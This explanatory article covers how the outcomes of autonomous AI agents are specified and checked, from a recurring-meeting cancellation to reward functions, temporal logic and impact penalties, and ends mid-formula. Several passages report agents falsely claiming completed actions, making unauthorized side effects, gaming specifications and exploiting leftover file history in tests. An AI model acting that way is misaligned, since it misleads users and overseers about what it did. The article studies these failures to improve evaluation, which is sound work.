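# Specifying and evaluating the intended outcomes of autonomous AI agents

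## What it means to specify and check an agent's outcome

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting on an environment and observing the results. Most current agents consist of a large language model connected to tools. The model can search a mailbox, edit a file or issue a refund, and it chooses each step based on what the last one returned. Specifying an agent's outcome means writing down what should be different when the agent finishes and what should be the same. Evaluating the outcome means comparing the state of the environment when the agent finishes with what the person wanted.

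Experts disagree about what counts as an agent. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an October 2025 workshop at which some definitions were based on tool use, some on the capacity to perceive, plan and act, and some on continual learning. The paper favours treating agency as a matter of degree. The dispute matters little here, because outcomes are hard to check when a system chooses its own steps and changes something outside itself.

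### One calendar request

A user asks an agent to cancel Tuesday's occurrence of the weekly review. The agent cancels the whole series and replies that Tuesday's meeting is canceled. A test then searches Tuesday for a review, finds none, and passes the run.

The *environment state* in this example is everything in the office system that can change, including calendar entries, invitations and messages in the attendees' inboxes. The *trajectory* is the full record of the run, from the agent's first search to its closing reply. The *intended outcome* is what the user wants, which includes leaving the reviews in later weeks where they are. A *specification* is any explicit statement of that outcome that the agent or its checker uses. It can contain a *goal condition*, which is a test on the final state that is true when the requested change is there ("no review on Tuesday"), and a set of *permitted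 effects*, which are the changes the agent may make on the way. A *side effect* is any change that is not part of the goal, and it is unauthorized if it falls outside the permitted effects. A *checker* is a program that decides from the state or the trajectory whether the run succeeded. A *judge* is a person or a language model that makes the same decision, and would suit questions such as whether the note to the attendees was polite.

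The test in the example has only a goal condition. Suppose ten reviews remain in the series and we count only whether each is present or absent at the end. The test passes 512 of the 1,024 possible calendars, although the user wanted only one.

A small mistake can lead to one of the other 511. In Google's calendar, a recurring event and its single instances are separate objects (*Recurring events*), so the scope of a cancellation can depend on which object's ID the agent supplies. Microsoft's cancel call for meeting organizers works on a whole event or, with the right ID, on one occurrence. The agent tool in Macro's *DeleteCalendarEvent* has an explicit scope setting, and its default, "all", removes the series. People make this mistake too. In a Google Groups thread, *Delete one of the recurring meetings* (2023), an administrator wanted to delete a single Wednesday meeting but found that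 the command removed every Wednesday's. The answer was that each instance has its own ID, with a date attached.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses the cancelled series to illustrate a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Each task separately lists the goal conditions and the changes the user has authorized. The researchers ran 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on all the tasks. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% also made an unauthorized change. Ambiguous requests account for much of that figure, because the agent should have asked first and any change counted against it. On requests with a clear target, like the calendar user's, the figure was 4.1% (60 of 1,477 runs). A checker with only the goal conditions would have recorded all 60 as successes.

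### Report, final state and consequence

The agent's last message, the final state of the calendar, and what then happens to the people in the office are separate facts, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

An agent's reply may claim an outcome that did not happen. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word "outcome" only for the final state of the environment. In its example, a flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. Salesforce uses the example of a refund to explain the design of its own benchmark for customer-service agents. To find out whether the refund happened, an evaluator would inspect the billing system rather than reread the chat, and would also check whether anything else had changed.

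*MCAIR* (2026), a paper on catching false completion reports, defines the mismatch formally. Let φ_exec(x, τ) be 1 if the trajectory τ supports the conclusion that the agent completed instruction x as required, and 0 otherwise. Let φ_report(x, R) be 1 if the final report R claims or strongly implies completion, and 0 otherwise. A run is faithful when the two values are equal, so an agent that fails and admits it counts as faithful. A run is unfaithful when φ_exec is 0 and φ_report is 1. The definition is only as good as the specification of what the instruction requires. If the requirement is only that Tuesday be free of reviews, the agent that deleted the series and reported success counts as faithful.

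Agents sometimes report actions they did not take. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the final state in 9,876 simulated customer-service runs. Among failed runs, 45% in the airline domain and 47% in retail ended with the agent claiming an action that had not taken place. The share was 3% in the telecom domain, where the simulated user could check the state independently. Across all runs, successful or not, there were 616 false claims, about 6%. The telecom result hints that false claims are rarer when someone else can check the state, but it comes from a single domain, and Advani wants more environments of that kind before drawing a causal conclusion.

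Agents also misreport their work outside simulations. Tang and colleagues searched 20,574 coding-agent sessions for misaligned behaviour, and 22.58% of the episodes they found were inaccurate self-reports (cited in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, 2026). An inaccurate report can be partly true. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), the agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch to the main repository and reported "Done". But the pull request the user had asked about tracked a different branch, in a contributor's copy, so the push did not update it.

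Inspecting the state would have caught that, but it does not show whether a change helped the user. Suppose the user wanted Tuesday afternoon free to finish a budget. The agent cancels that day's occurrence of a recurring meeting, and a colleague who sees the empty hour books it for something else. The agent's report is true and it made the change the user requested, but the user no longer has the afternoon free. If the agent cancels the whole series instead, the harm appears a week after the run has passed its test, when nobody turns up to the next meeting and a decision has to wait.

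*Task Success Is Not Enough* measures whether a change stayed within the user's authorization and states that it does not estimate harm. Tabassi and colleagues argue that nobody can evaluate agents' capabilities apart from their downstream consequences, but they leave methods for evaluating the two together to future research. One practical reason checks so often end at the final state is that a program can read that state as soon as the run ends.

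### Ideal, design and revealed specification

In 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind divided the technical problems of AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning*, which credits them with the division, describes specification as defining the purpose of the system. Within specification, Ortega, Maini and colleagues distinguished what the designer wants, what the designer writes down, and what the system's behaviour shows.

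Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain the three specifications using the example of a robot that moves a mug. The *ideal specification* is a hypothetical full description of what the designer wants: move the mug from one place to another within a certain time, without breaking it or anything else. The *design specification* is the stand-in that the designer builds into the system, perhaps a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and penalizes slowness or a wrong final position. The *revealed specification* is what the robot does in use. The distinction also applies to people, as in their example of compulsory office training. Management wants employees to understand a topic and requires everyone to attend a session once a year, but employees sit through the session and mostly ignore it. LawAI's *The governance misspecification problem* applies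 the same three terms to legal rules.

In the calendar example, the ideal specification might be that there is no review this Tuesday, every other review stays as it was, the attendees are told once, and nobody else is bothered. The user wrote seven words and the developer wrote a test with one condition, so the example has two design specifications, one for the agent and one for the checker, and they do not match.

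This matters for assigning fault. The user's request names one occurrence, so an agent that cancels the whole series has departed from it, and the error lies between the design and revealed specifications. Measured against the test, though, the agent did nothing wrong, because the test doesn't check the other weeks. By that measure, the fault lies between the ideal and design specifications. The same mistake therefore has a cause at each gap. Fixing only the agent would leave a test that passes bad runs, while fixing only the test would catch the cancelled series after the attendees had received their notices.

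Other things can go wrong with the same request:

| What happens | Where the fault lies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two weekly reviews fall on Tuesday and the agent cancels the wrong one | Ideal–design | The user had one in mind but wrote words that fit both |
| The agent cancels next Tuesday's review, although the request gave the date | Design–revealed | The request was clear and the behaviour departed from it |
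| The agent cancels nothing and reports success | Design–revealed | Neither the change nor the report matches the request |
| The agent cancels the occurrence without telling the attendees | Ideal–design | The user took a notice for granted and did not mention it |
| The test demands that the record be absent and rejects an occurrence with the status "cancelled" | Ideal–design | The developer wrote down one form of success and left out another |

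The rejected run in the last row is a *false fail*, a success that the check counts as a failure. The cancelled series that passes is a *false pass*. Some cases are harder to classify. For example, an agent using Macro's tool might leave the scope setting blank and delete the series by default. One can call that the agent's error, since the tool's documentation describes the setting and advises confirming with the user before any deletion. One can also count the default as part of the design specification, even though neither the user nor the test's author wrote it.

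One failure that can arise from these gaps is specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the written goal or its checker without producing the intended outcome. A system may also have learned in training to plan toward a different goal that happened to agree with the written one during tests. Rudner and Toner point out that closing both gaps would not make an agent harmless, because its designer may have bad intentions or not care about the damage. A user can also want an outcome that harms someone else, such as canceling a meeting that a colleague badly needs.

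The ideal specification is hypothetical, so nobody can test an agent against it directly, but researchers can approximate it in worlds small enough to describe completely. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a suite of simple simulated environments and scored agents with a performance function that the agents could not observe, separate from the reward they were trying to maximize. A high reward with a low performance score shows that the written goal differs from the intended one. A person also has to write the performance function. For an agent working in an office, no such function exists unless somebody states what the agent should have left unchanged.

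### Why agents are harder to check than single answers

A grader can compare a single answer with a reference, and the user can ignore the answer if it is wrong. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) says that agents change the question from whether an output is correct to whether a system behaved correctly over time, under uncertainty and within its constraints.

To free up Tuesday, the agent can fetch the instance and set its status to cancelled, use a dedicated cancel call, or ask the user a question first. Anthropic reports that tests which prescribe a sequence of tool calls are too brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not anticipate. It recommends that developers usually grade what the agent produced rather than the steps it took. In the calendar example, this works only if the check covers the whole outcome,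 including all ten reviews and the inboxes. Even then, the specified outcome can be too narrow. In a flight-booking task from τ2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written. Anthropic considers its solution better for the user, but an airline might disagree.

An agent may also take steps that nobody specified. Microsoft's call for cancelling a meeting takes an optional comment, which goes to every attendee. The user gave no wording, so an agent that uses the field has to make something up. In a worked example in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint. Four of the eleven models sent the reply and also commented on a linked internal ticket. A thoughtful assistant might have done that too, and the benchmark's designers acknowledge that their boundary is a deliberately strict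 default. If the written task omits something the checker depends on, the score is meaningless. El Filali and Bedar note that when a coding task gives no location for a file but the test expects a particular one, the evaluation measures guesswork.

The agent also sees only part of the state. By default, Google's event listing returns the recurring event but not its ordinary instances. An agent that lists the calendar this way finds a weekly review but no separate entry for Tuesday, and it has only the series ID. A different setting lists the instances instead of the series. Feedback after the action can be just as incomplete. When Microsoft's cancel call succeeds, the server returns a code meaning "accepted" and an empty body. The agent has no evidence of how much it cancelled unless it checks the calendar again, and neither does a checker that reads only the trajectory.

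By that time the change may be permanent. Macro warns that its tool sends the deletion to Google immediately, that attendees are notified, and that the deletion can't be undone. If an agent deletes the series, notices the error and recreates the series, the calendar can look right while a dozen people are unsure whether to come. Later steps also start from the state that earlier steps left, so mistakes compound. Tabassi and colleagues expect this to matter more as runs lengthen from hours toward weeks. The starting state is therefore as much a part of the test as the instruction. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the file history left by previous attempts.

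An agent given the same request twice may take different steps, so one run is weak evidence of how the next will go. Anthropic distinguishes the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds from the chance that all k succeed. The second matters to someone who delegates their calendar to an agent, and it falls quickly as k grows. An agent that gets such a request right three times in four has about a 42% chance of getting three in a row right.

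## Stating the goal as a reward or a logical formula

The test in the calendar example checked only the final state, but many tasks also restrict what happens on the way there. Suppose a hospital robot must deliver a parcel to the pharmacy, then return to its base, and never enter the ward. Finding it at its base with an empty tray doesn't show whether it drove through the ward. Engineers have two established ways to specify such a task. They can assign numbers to what the robot does and have it maximize the total, or they can state conditions that the whole run either meets or fails.

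### The delivery as a reward

Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error, works with numbers. It describes the environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. R(s, a) is the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s. The *return* of a run is the sum of these numbers, with later ones counting for less:

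G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

A *policy* picks an action for every state. Its value is its expected return, averaged over the random outcomes possible in the environment, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest value. Much of the field assumes the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that anything people mean by a goal can be expressed as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward.

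A designer might give the hospital robot a reward of 1 for getting back to base after the delivery and −0.1 for each step inside the ward. Suppose the shortest trip takes 10 steps, the fifth of them in the ward, the detour takes 14, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The return is 0.9⁹ − 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.32, for the shortcut and 0.9¹³, or about 0.25, for the detour, so the robot drives through the ward even though the instruction was never to enter it. The penalty would have to exceed about 0.2 to keep the robot out, and that threshold changes with the distances and the discount factor.

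### The delivery as a formula

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for reasoning about programs in 1977, has no prices. Its basic terms are propositions such as "the robot is in the ward", each true or false in every state of a run. Designers combine them with "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), and with four operators about time:

- **Next:** X p is true if p is true in the following state.
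- **Until:** p U q is true if q is true now or later and p is true in every state before that.
- **Eventually:** F p is true if p is true now or in some later state.
- **Always:** G p is true if p is true now and in every later state.

The delivery then becomes

F (delivered ∧ F base) ∧ G ¬ward

where "delivered" is true at the moment the robot hands over the parcel. The nesting fixes the order of events. The formula F delivered ∧ F base ∧ G ¬ward looks much the same, but the robot starts at its base and "eventually" includes the present. It would meet the second condition before moving and would never have to come back. The other two operators cover finer demands. If the tray must stay locked until the handover, the designer adds locked U delivered. If a receipt must print in the very next step, the addition is G (delivered → X receipt).

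Standard linear temporal logic (LTL) describes infinite sequences of states, but an agent's run ends. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, therefore defines the safety of a plan using a version of LTL for finite runs. Signal temporal logic, a related logic common in robotics, adds time limits and measured quantities.

A run either satisfies a formula or doesn't. A robot that takes six hours to finish a task can satisfy the same formula as one that takes six minutes, so designers who care about speed still have a reason to use a reward function.

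### Joining the two with a reward machine

A *reward machine*, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues described in 2018, is a small automaton that tracks how far the task has got and pays out rewards accordingly. The delivery needs one with four stages:

| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet delivered | Handover at the pharmacy | Delivered | 0 |
| Delivered | Arrival at base | Finished | 1 |
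| Not yet delivered, or delivered | Entry into the ward | Failed | 0 |
| Any | Anything else | No change | 0 |

The reward depends on the robot's stage in the task as well as its position, because arriving at base is worth 1 after the delivery and nothing before it. If the designer treats position and stage together as the state, the state determines the reward and ordinary reinforcement learning applies again. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) explains that most methods for LTL objectives take the same approach, turning the formula into an automaton, combining it with the environment into one larger decision process, and defining a reward there.

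With this machine the ward shortcut earns 0 and the detour still earns 0.25, so the robot stays out of the ward. But random events can still make a riskier route score higher. Suppose a 10-step route runs past the ward door, and in one run out of five somebody pushes the robot inside. The route's expected return is 0.8 × 0.9⁹, about 0.31, which beats the 0.25 for the 14-step route, even though the longer route always satisfies the formula. With γ at 0.99, the 10-step route's expected return is 0.73 and the 14-step route's is 0.88, so the longer route wins. A reward for a formula therefore needs settings under which the highest expected return coincides with the highest chance of satisfying the formula. Shao criticizes existing methods with such guarantees for leaving it unclear how to choose those settings in practice and for needing too much data.

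### Tasks that no reward on single steps can capture

A reward function is *Markov* if it depends only on the current step. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied tasks defined by a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. They proved that for each kind of task, there is some environment and task that no Markov reward function can express. One example is a robot on a grid that may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one.

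Another example has the structure of an "exclusive or", and simple arithmetic shows why it fails. Let a robot pass two junctions, one after the other, and turn left or right at each. The task is to turn left at exactly one of them. Write r₁(L) for the reward for turning left at the first junction, and so on. The values of the two acceptable policies add up to

[r₁(L) + γr₂(R)] + [r₁(R) + γr₂(L)]

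and the values of the two unacceptable ones add up to

[r₁(L) + γr₂(L)] + [r₁(R) + γr₂(R)].

These sums contain the same four terms, so the designer cannot choose rewards that make both acceptable policies worth more than both unacceptable ones. That would require the reward at the second junction to depend on what the robot did at the first.

A reward machine lets the reward depend on the first turn by adding a record of that turn to the state. The theorem, however, is about rewards on a state fixed in advance. Abel and colleagues argue that this case still matters in practice because rewards on whole histories are hard to learn from, since the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length. Another of their counterexamples is less troubling because, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out, it asks for a preference between policies that differ only in a state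 neither of them ever reaches.

Failures of this kind also occur outside hand-picked cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward function. They also give an efficient algorithm that returns a suitable function if one exists and otherwise reports that none does. The algorithm has to know the environment, and a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two buildings but none that works in both. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that rewards with several components can pick out any set of deterministic policies, but it gives no algorithm for checking whether a given number of components is enough.

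### What non-experts write

Proofs about what a reward can express assume that somebody writes the right one. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested how well people without AI expertise write rewards compared with goals. A goal in the study was a list of facts that should be true at the end.

The study had 30 participants recruited online, 21 of whom had never taken an AI course. Half wrote specifications and half predicted behaviour from specifications. Everyone used both goals and rewards, in varying order, in three simple worlds: a robot moving a suitcase, blocks on a table, and a self-driving car with a passenger and a battery to charge. The writers watched a video of some behaviour, then either selected the facts that made up the goal or, for a reward, filled in a grid of points for taking an action while a fact was true, such as 50 points for ending the task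 while holding the suitcase.

The study counts a specification as correct for a behaviour if that behaviour is an optimal way of meeting it. A specification is *underspecified* if other behaviours are also optimal. It is *overspecified* if it makes only that behaviour optimal but could do so with fewer facts or fewer non-zero entries in the grid. A grid of zeros is therefore correct for every behaviour, because all behaviours score the same, but it is also about as underspecified as a specification can be.

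Rani and colleagues expected goals to be easier than reward functions. In the main study, 17.8% of the goals and 46.7% of the reward functions were correct. People writing goals tended to include facts that were true for only part of the video, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot had put it down by the end. The study was rerun on five people with videos that highlighted when a fact stopped being true, and 73.3% of the goals and 66.7% of the reward functions were correct. In a second variant, 15 people scored facts without reference to actions, and 66.7% were correct with both methods. The people predicting behaviour chose the right video out of three 93.3% of the time from goals and 91.1% of the time from reward functions.

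The finding that non-experts do equally well with rewards thus comes from the follow-ups and the prediction task, while the main comparison favoured rewards outright. The scoring gave rewards a slight advantage, because a reward function that also allowed other behaviours still counted as correct, whereas a goal with a missing fact counted as wrong. This leniency accounts for 8.9 of the 46.7 points. Even so, 86.7% of the writers found goals easier, and rewards took them about 1.8 times as long to write. They also overspecified more often than they underspecified, contrary to the researchers' expectation. Rani and colleagues call the results preliminary. Nothing in their worlds happened by chance, and each world had only six or seven facts, so a participant could go through them all, which nobody can do with an office calendar.

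### From plain instructions to formulas

Most users will never fill in a table of rewards or write a temporal logic formula. They will describe the goal in a sentence, and a language model will have to translate it. The danger is that the model produces a well-formed formula that doesn't mean what the user's sentence meant.

*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a mistranslation into signal temporal logic. The intended rule was that whenever one thing happens, another must hold from 3 to 12 time units afterwards. The translation attached the time window to the whole rule, so the rule applied only between 3 and 12 units after the start and would have missed later violations. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 twenty worked examples, and 48% of its signal temporal logic formulas differed in meaning from the reference. For LTL, the error rate was 65% on the simplest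 instructions and 50% on the harder ones. Nearly all the errors on the simplest instructions were a wrong operator or wrong grouping, like confusing F delivered ∧ F base with F (delivered ∧ F base).

Some of this is probably a matter of convention. A small model that other researchers had trained for the task had an error rate of about 2%, and the benchmark gives conflicting reference formulas for 114 instructions. But the same gap appears in other work. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a system built for the purpose, produced grammatical formulas 93.7% of the time but formulas with the right meaning only 27.8% of the time. The older general models it was compared with, such as GPT-4o, did worse on both measures. *LTLGuard* (2026) added grammar constraints and other checks to small models. This raised the share of valid formulas from one of them, Mistral-7B, from 10.0% to 92.8%, but the share with the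 right meaning reached only 38.5%. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language had the right meaning. They rate the certainty of most of the field's main claims, including their own, as very low.

The best recent figures are much higher. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) uses a richer logic that also covers what groups of agents can bring about. GPT-5.4 translated 86% of instructions correctly when given examples and 69% without them. The language model that agreed best with human experts marked the answers for the 86% figure, but when GPT-5.4 marked the same answers, it accepted only 63%. Some instructions have no single right translation. "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area" may mean that each rover can do so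 alone or that they can do so as a team, and Aruta and colleagues require both formulas.

When a formula is used to check an agent, the errors that matter most are those that make it too easy to satisfy. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) classifies the faults in its failed translations, some of which had more than one. The most common fault, with 32 cases, was leaving out part of the requirement. In 23 cases, the formula could be true even though the system had violated the requirement. A checker using such a formula would produce false passes even if the checker itself worked correctly.

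One response is to withhold doubtful translations. Wang and colleagues translate each formula back into English to compare it with the original instruction, and sample several translations to see whether they agree. They accept only formulas that score above a calibrated threshold on these checks. When they allowed the method to accept wrong formulas for at most 10% of all instructions, it accepted 34.7% of the signal temporal logic translations and none of the LTL ones. Since the 10% is a share of all instructions, more than a quarter of the accepted formulas could still be wrong.

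Even a perfectly translated formula has basic terms that must be connected to the world. For the hospital robot, something has to decide where the ward begins. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) warns that scores overstate a translator's performance when it does not have to make this connection itself. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, note that for language-model agents a fallible model may make such decisions, for example whether food is "rotten". They also describe an email agent that leaks a password between reading a message and answering it, yet fully complies with its rule because the rule's terms cover only reading and sending. The delivery formula has the same gap, so a robot can block a fire exit on its way to the pharmacy and still satisfy it.

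### The written goal as evidence

Since written goals go wrong this often, an agent might do better to treat them as clues. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent treat a reward function as evidence of what its designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. The paper compares this to ordinary conversation, where "Some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

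In their model, φ(ξ) lists the features of a trajectory ξ, such as how many steps it takes and how many squares of lava it crosses. A vector of weights w turns the features into a reward, wᵀφ(ξ). The designer's true weights are w\*, the weights she writes down are w̃, and M̃ is the training environment she wrote them for. The model assumes she is likelier to choose w̃ the better it works there by her true standard:

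P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp( β · E[ w\*ᵀφ(ξ) | ξ ~ π(ξ | w̃, M̃) ] )

Here π is the behaviour she expects from an agent that follows w̃, and β measures how good she is at writing rewards. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each candidate for the true weights is proportional to this likelihood times the candidate's prior probability. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states that, for this to work, the agent has to know the written reward, the alternatives the designer could have written, and the behaviour each would have produced.

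Suppose the designer trained her robot on a map without lava and gave lava no weight in the reward. The robot now has to choose between a 4-step route across lava and an 8-step route around it. Each step has a reward of −1, and the true weight of crossing the lava is either 0 or −10, with equal prior probability. No trajectory on the training map touched lava, so the designer's choice of reward is equally likely under both weights and the probabilities stay at one half. The lava route has an expected return of −4 + ½ × (−10) = −9. The longer route returns −8, so the robot goes around. A robot that took the written reward literally would compare −4 with −8 and cross the lava.

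The robot goes round only by a narrow margin, and it would cross if the probability of −10 fell below 40%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximizing the expected reward is the same as planning with the average weight, here −5, so the agent's uncertainty has no separate effect on its choice. They instead have the agent sample candidate weights and choose the route that does best in the worst case. If the sample contains −10, the agent compares −14 for crossing with −8 for going round, and goes round however unlikely −10 is. The drawback of this caution is that the agent also avoids unfamiliar things that are good.

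"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a simulated grid of dirt and grass, where lava appeared only after training. The method kept the agent off the lava far more often than planning that took the stated reward literally, even when the agent had only raw sensor-like readings and no feature for lava. Both methods did worse when a classifier trained on the familiar terrain processed the readings first. The literal planner did worse because the classifier could label lava as the target. Inverse reward design did worse because working from the classifier's labels instead of the raw readings made it harder to infer a reward that fitted the designer's choice and to estimate how uncertain that reward was.

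An *assistance game* extends the idea from one written message to everything the person does. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines it as a Markov game, a decision process with more than one player, in which a human and an assistant act to maximize a shared reward function that the assistant doesn't know at first. If the designer walks around the lava herself, that is also evidence of what the function rewards. Assistance games go back to Fern and colleagues in 2014 and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016, who called the approach "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning".

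### When the prior or the model of the person is wrong

The obvious objection is that this moves the problem from the reward to the assumptions behind the inference. If the prior gives −10 a probability of only 10%, the lava route has an expected return of −5 and the robot crosses. If the prior excludes −10, no evidence can add it, and planning for the worst case won't help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot work well unless the prior includes something close to the true reward, and that a poor choice of features, such as describing terrain by its colour values, may prevent this.

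A wrong model of the designer can do as much damage. Suppose the training map did contain the lava and the same two routes, but the designer forgot about the lava. If β is 1 and she can write a weight of either 0 or −10, the formula implies that a designer whose true weight was −10 would write 0 only about once in 400 times, because the robot would then cross the lava on the training map. The robot therefore treats her oversight as a deliberate choice and concludes that the lava is almost certainly safe. It is now more confident than it was before it saw the reward.

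Real people make errors that the model leaves out. In the model, a designer's mistakes are independent, but the participants in the study by Rani and colleagues shared a systematic error of listing facts that were true only on the way to the goal. Abel and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the rewards people give depend on the learner's whole policy, whereas in the standard theory they depend on its current state.

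One reply is that taking the reward literally is also a prior, an extreme one that gives the written weights a probability of 1. In the first lava example, if lava is harmful, any prior that puts the probability of harm above 40% does better than the literal reading. Another reply is to let the agent gather more evidence. If the robot could learn the true weight before setting out, it would cross when lava is harmless and go round when it isn't, for an expected return of −6. Asking the designer is therefore worth up to 2 steps, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be key. They left better models of designers' biases to future work. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from the same assumption, that the agent doesn't know the true reward and the written one only approximates it.

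The number of goals an assistant can consider has grown since 2025. Earlier assistance games mostly had about ten possible settings of the reward or fewer, in small grids with goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. *AssistanceZero* works with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, which its researchers consider similar in structure to the goals real people bring to an assistant. A set that large is less likely to leave out what the person wants. The assistant must still infer the goal from the person's actions, which requires a model of how people act.

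## Stating which effects are permitted, and when to ask

A designer could add clauses about fire exits and wet floors to the hospital robot's delivery formula, but the list would never be complete. One alternative is to penalize every change the agent causes. Another is to list the changes the agent may make and forbid the rest. Both leave doubtful cases in which the agent has to decide whether to ask.

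### A penalty for impact

An impact penalty subtracts from the reward a multiple of the distance between the state after the agent's action and some baseline:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · d(s′, b)

Here s′ is the state after action a, b is the baseline state, d measures how far apart the two are, and λ sets the weight of this impact relative to progress on the task. The agent ignores its impact when λ is 0 and does nothing when λ is high enough.

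Simply counting changed objects would treat a moved chair like a broken one. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) instead measures which states the agent can still get to. The reachability of state y from state x is

Reach(x, y) = max_π E[γᵣᴺ]

where N is the number of steps that policy π needs to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor. The value is 1 if the agent is already at y, shrinks as the trip gets longer, and is 0 if no policy ever gets there. Relative reachability is the average loss over the set S of all states:

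d(s′, b) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(Reach(b, y) − Reach(s′, y), 0)

Suppose a trolley blocks the corridor, and the robot can push it but not pull it. The robot could reach all 100 possible arrangements of the floor from the baseline. If it pushes the trolley into a corner, it can reach only 20. With γᵣ set to 1, so that travel time doesn't matter, the distance is 0.8. If the robot instead pushes the trolley along the corridor, where it can go round and push the trolley back, the distance is 0.

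*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) replaced states with goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which need not have anything to do with the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the agent could get under the i-th of them after taking action a, and a₀ is the action of doing nothing. In the form given by Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the agent then maximizes

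R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a₀)

If the robot could get 10 and 6 on two auxiliary goals by standing still, and 10 and 2 after pushing the trolley into the corner, the fraction is 4/16, or 0.25. It would also be 0.25 if the push instead raised the 6 to 10. Penalizing gains as well as losses discourages the robot from acquiring abilities that its task doesn't require. The method relies on the hunch that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will often stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody managed to write that goal down.

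### Choosing the baseline

Using the agent's starting state as the baseline, which is the obvious choice, can penalize the agent for changes it did not cause. If a nurse moves the trolley after the robot starts, the robot incurs a penalty, which it can reduce by moving the trolley back. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) raises this problem.

The problem in the nurse example is solved if the current state is compared with the state that would have arisen had the agent done nothing since the start. But this comparison also gives the agent a reason to undo effects that people wanted. Suppose a robot earns a reward for lifting a parcel off a conveyor belt that leads to an incinerator. Without the robot, the parcel would have burned. If the penalty counts gains as well as losses, the robot can collect its reward and then reduce its penalty by putting the parcel back on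 the belt. Similarly, an agent that earns its reward at the moment it cancels Tuesday's review could restore the review afterwards to reduce its penalty.

The usual remedy is a *stepwise* baseline, which compares the action with doing nothing for one step from the current state. Once the parcel is off the belt, putting it back is a new change and incurs a penalty. Doing nothing never incurs one, and the agent is penalized for each effect only once. However, a mistake becomes part of the baseline as soon as the agent makes it. A robot that has pushed the trolley somewhere inconvenient has no reason to fetch it, and under attainable utility preservation the repair can incur a second penalty. Doing nothing is also unsafe for some agents, such as one driving a car, which may run off the road if the agent stops steering for one step.

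For an office agent, it is hard to decide what counts as part of the state. If a reachability penalty covered only calendar entries, the penalty for deleting a whole series would be small, since the agent could create it again. Including the attendees' inboxes fixes that, but then even the correct cancellation incurs a large penalty, because nobody can unsend the notices and the penalty doesn't take into account which changes the user asked for.

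### Impact penalties since 2025

Overman and Bayati list three limitations of attainable utility preservation. The agent has to compute the best achievable return for every auxiliary reward, the designer has no principled way to choose λ, and nothing guarantees how often the agent will do damage. Their own method replaces the auxiliary returns with scores from any available overseers, such as small language models or hand-written checks. Each overseer scores the proposed action and a safe fallback, for instance deferring to a person, and the penalty is the sum of the differences. The method then adjusts λ after every action:

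λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

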